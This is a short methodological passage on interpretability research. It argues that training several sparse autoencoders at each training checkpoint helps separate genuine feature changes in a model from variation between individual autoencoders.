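Training several SAEs at each checkpoint would help to distinguish changes in the model from variation between SAEs. A feature that appears in nearly all the SAEs at step 10,000 and in none at step 1,000 is probably new to the model. If a feature appears in half of the SAEs at both checkpoints, training only one SAE per checkpoint would often make it look as if the model had gained or lost that feature.
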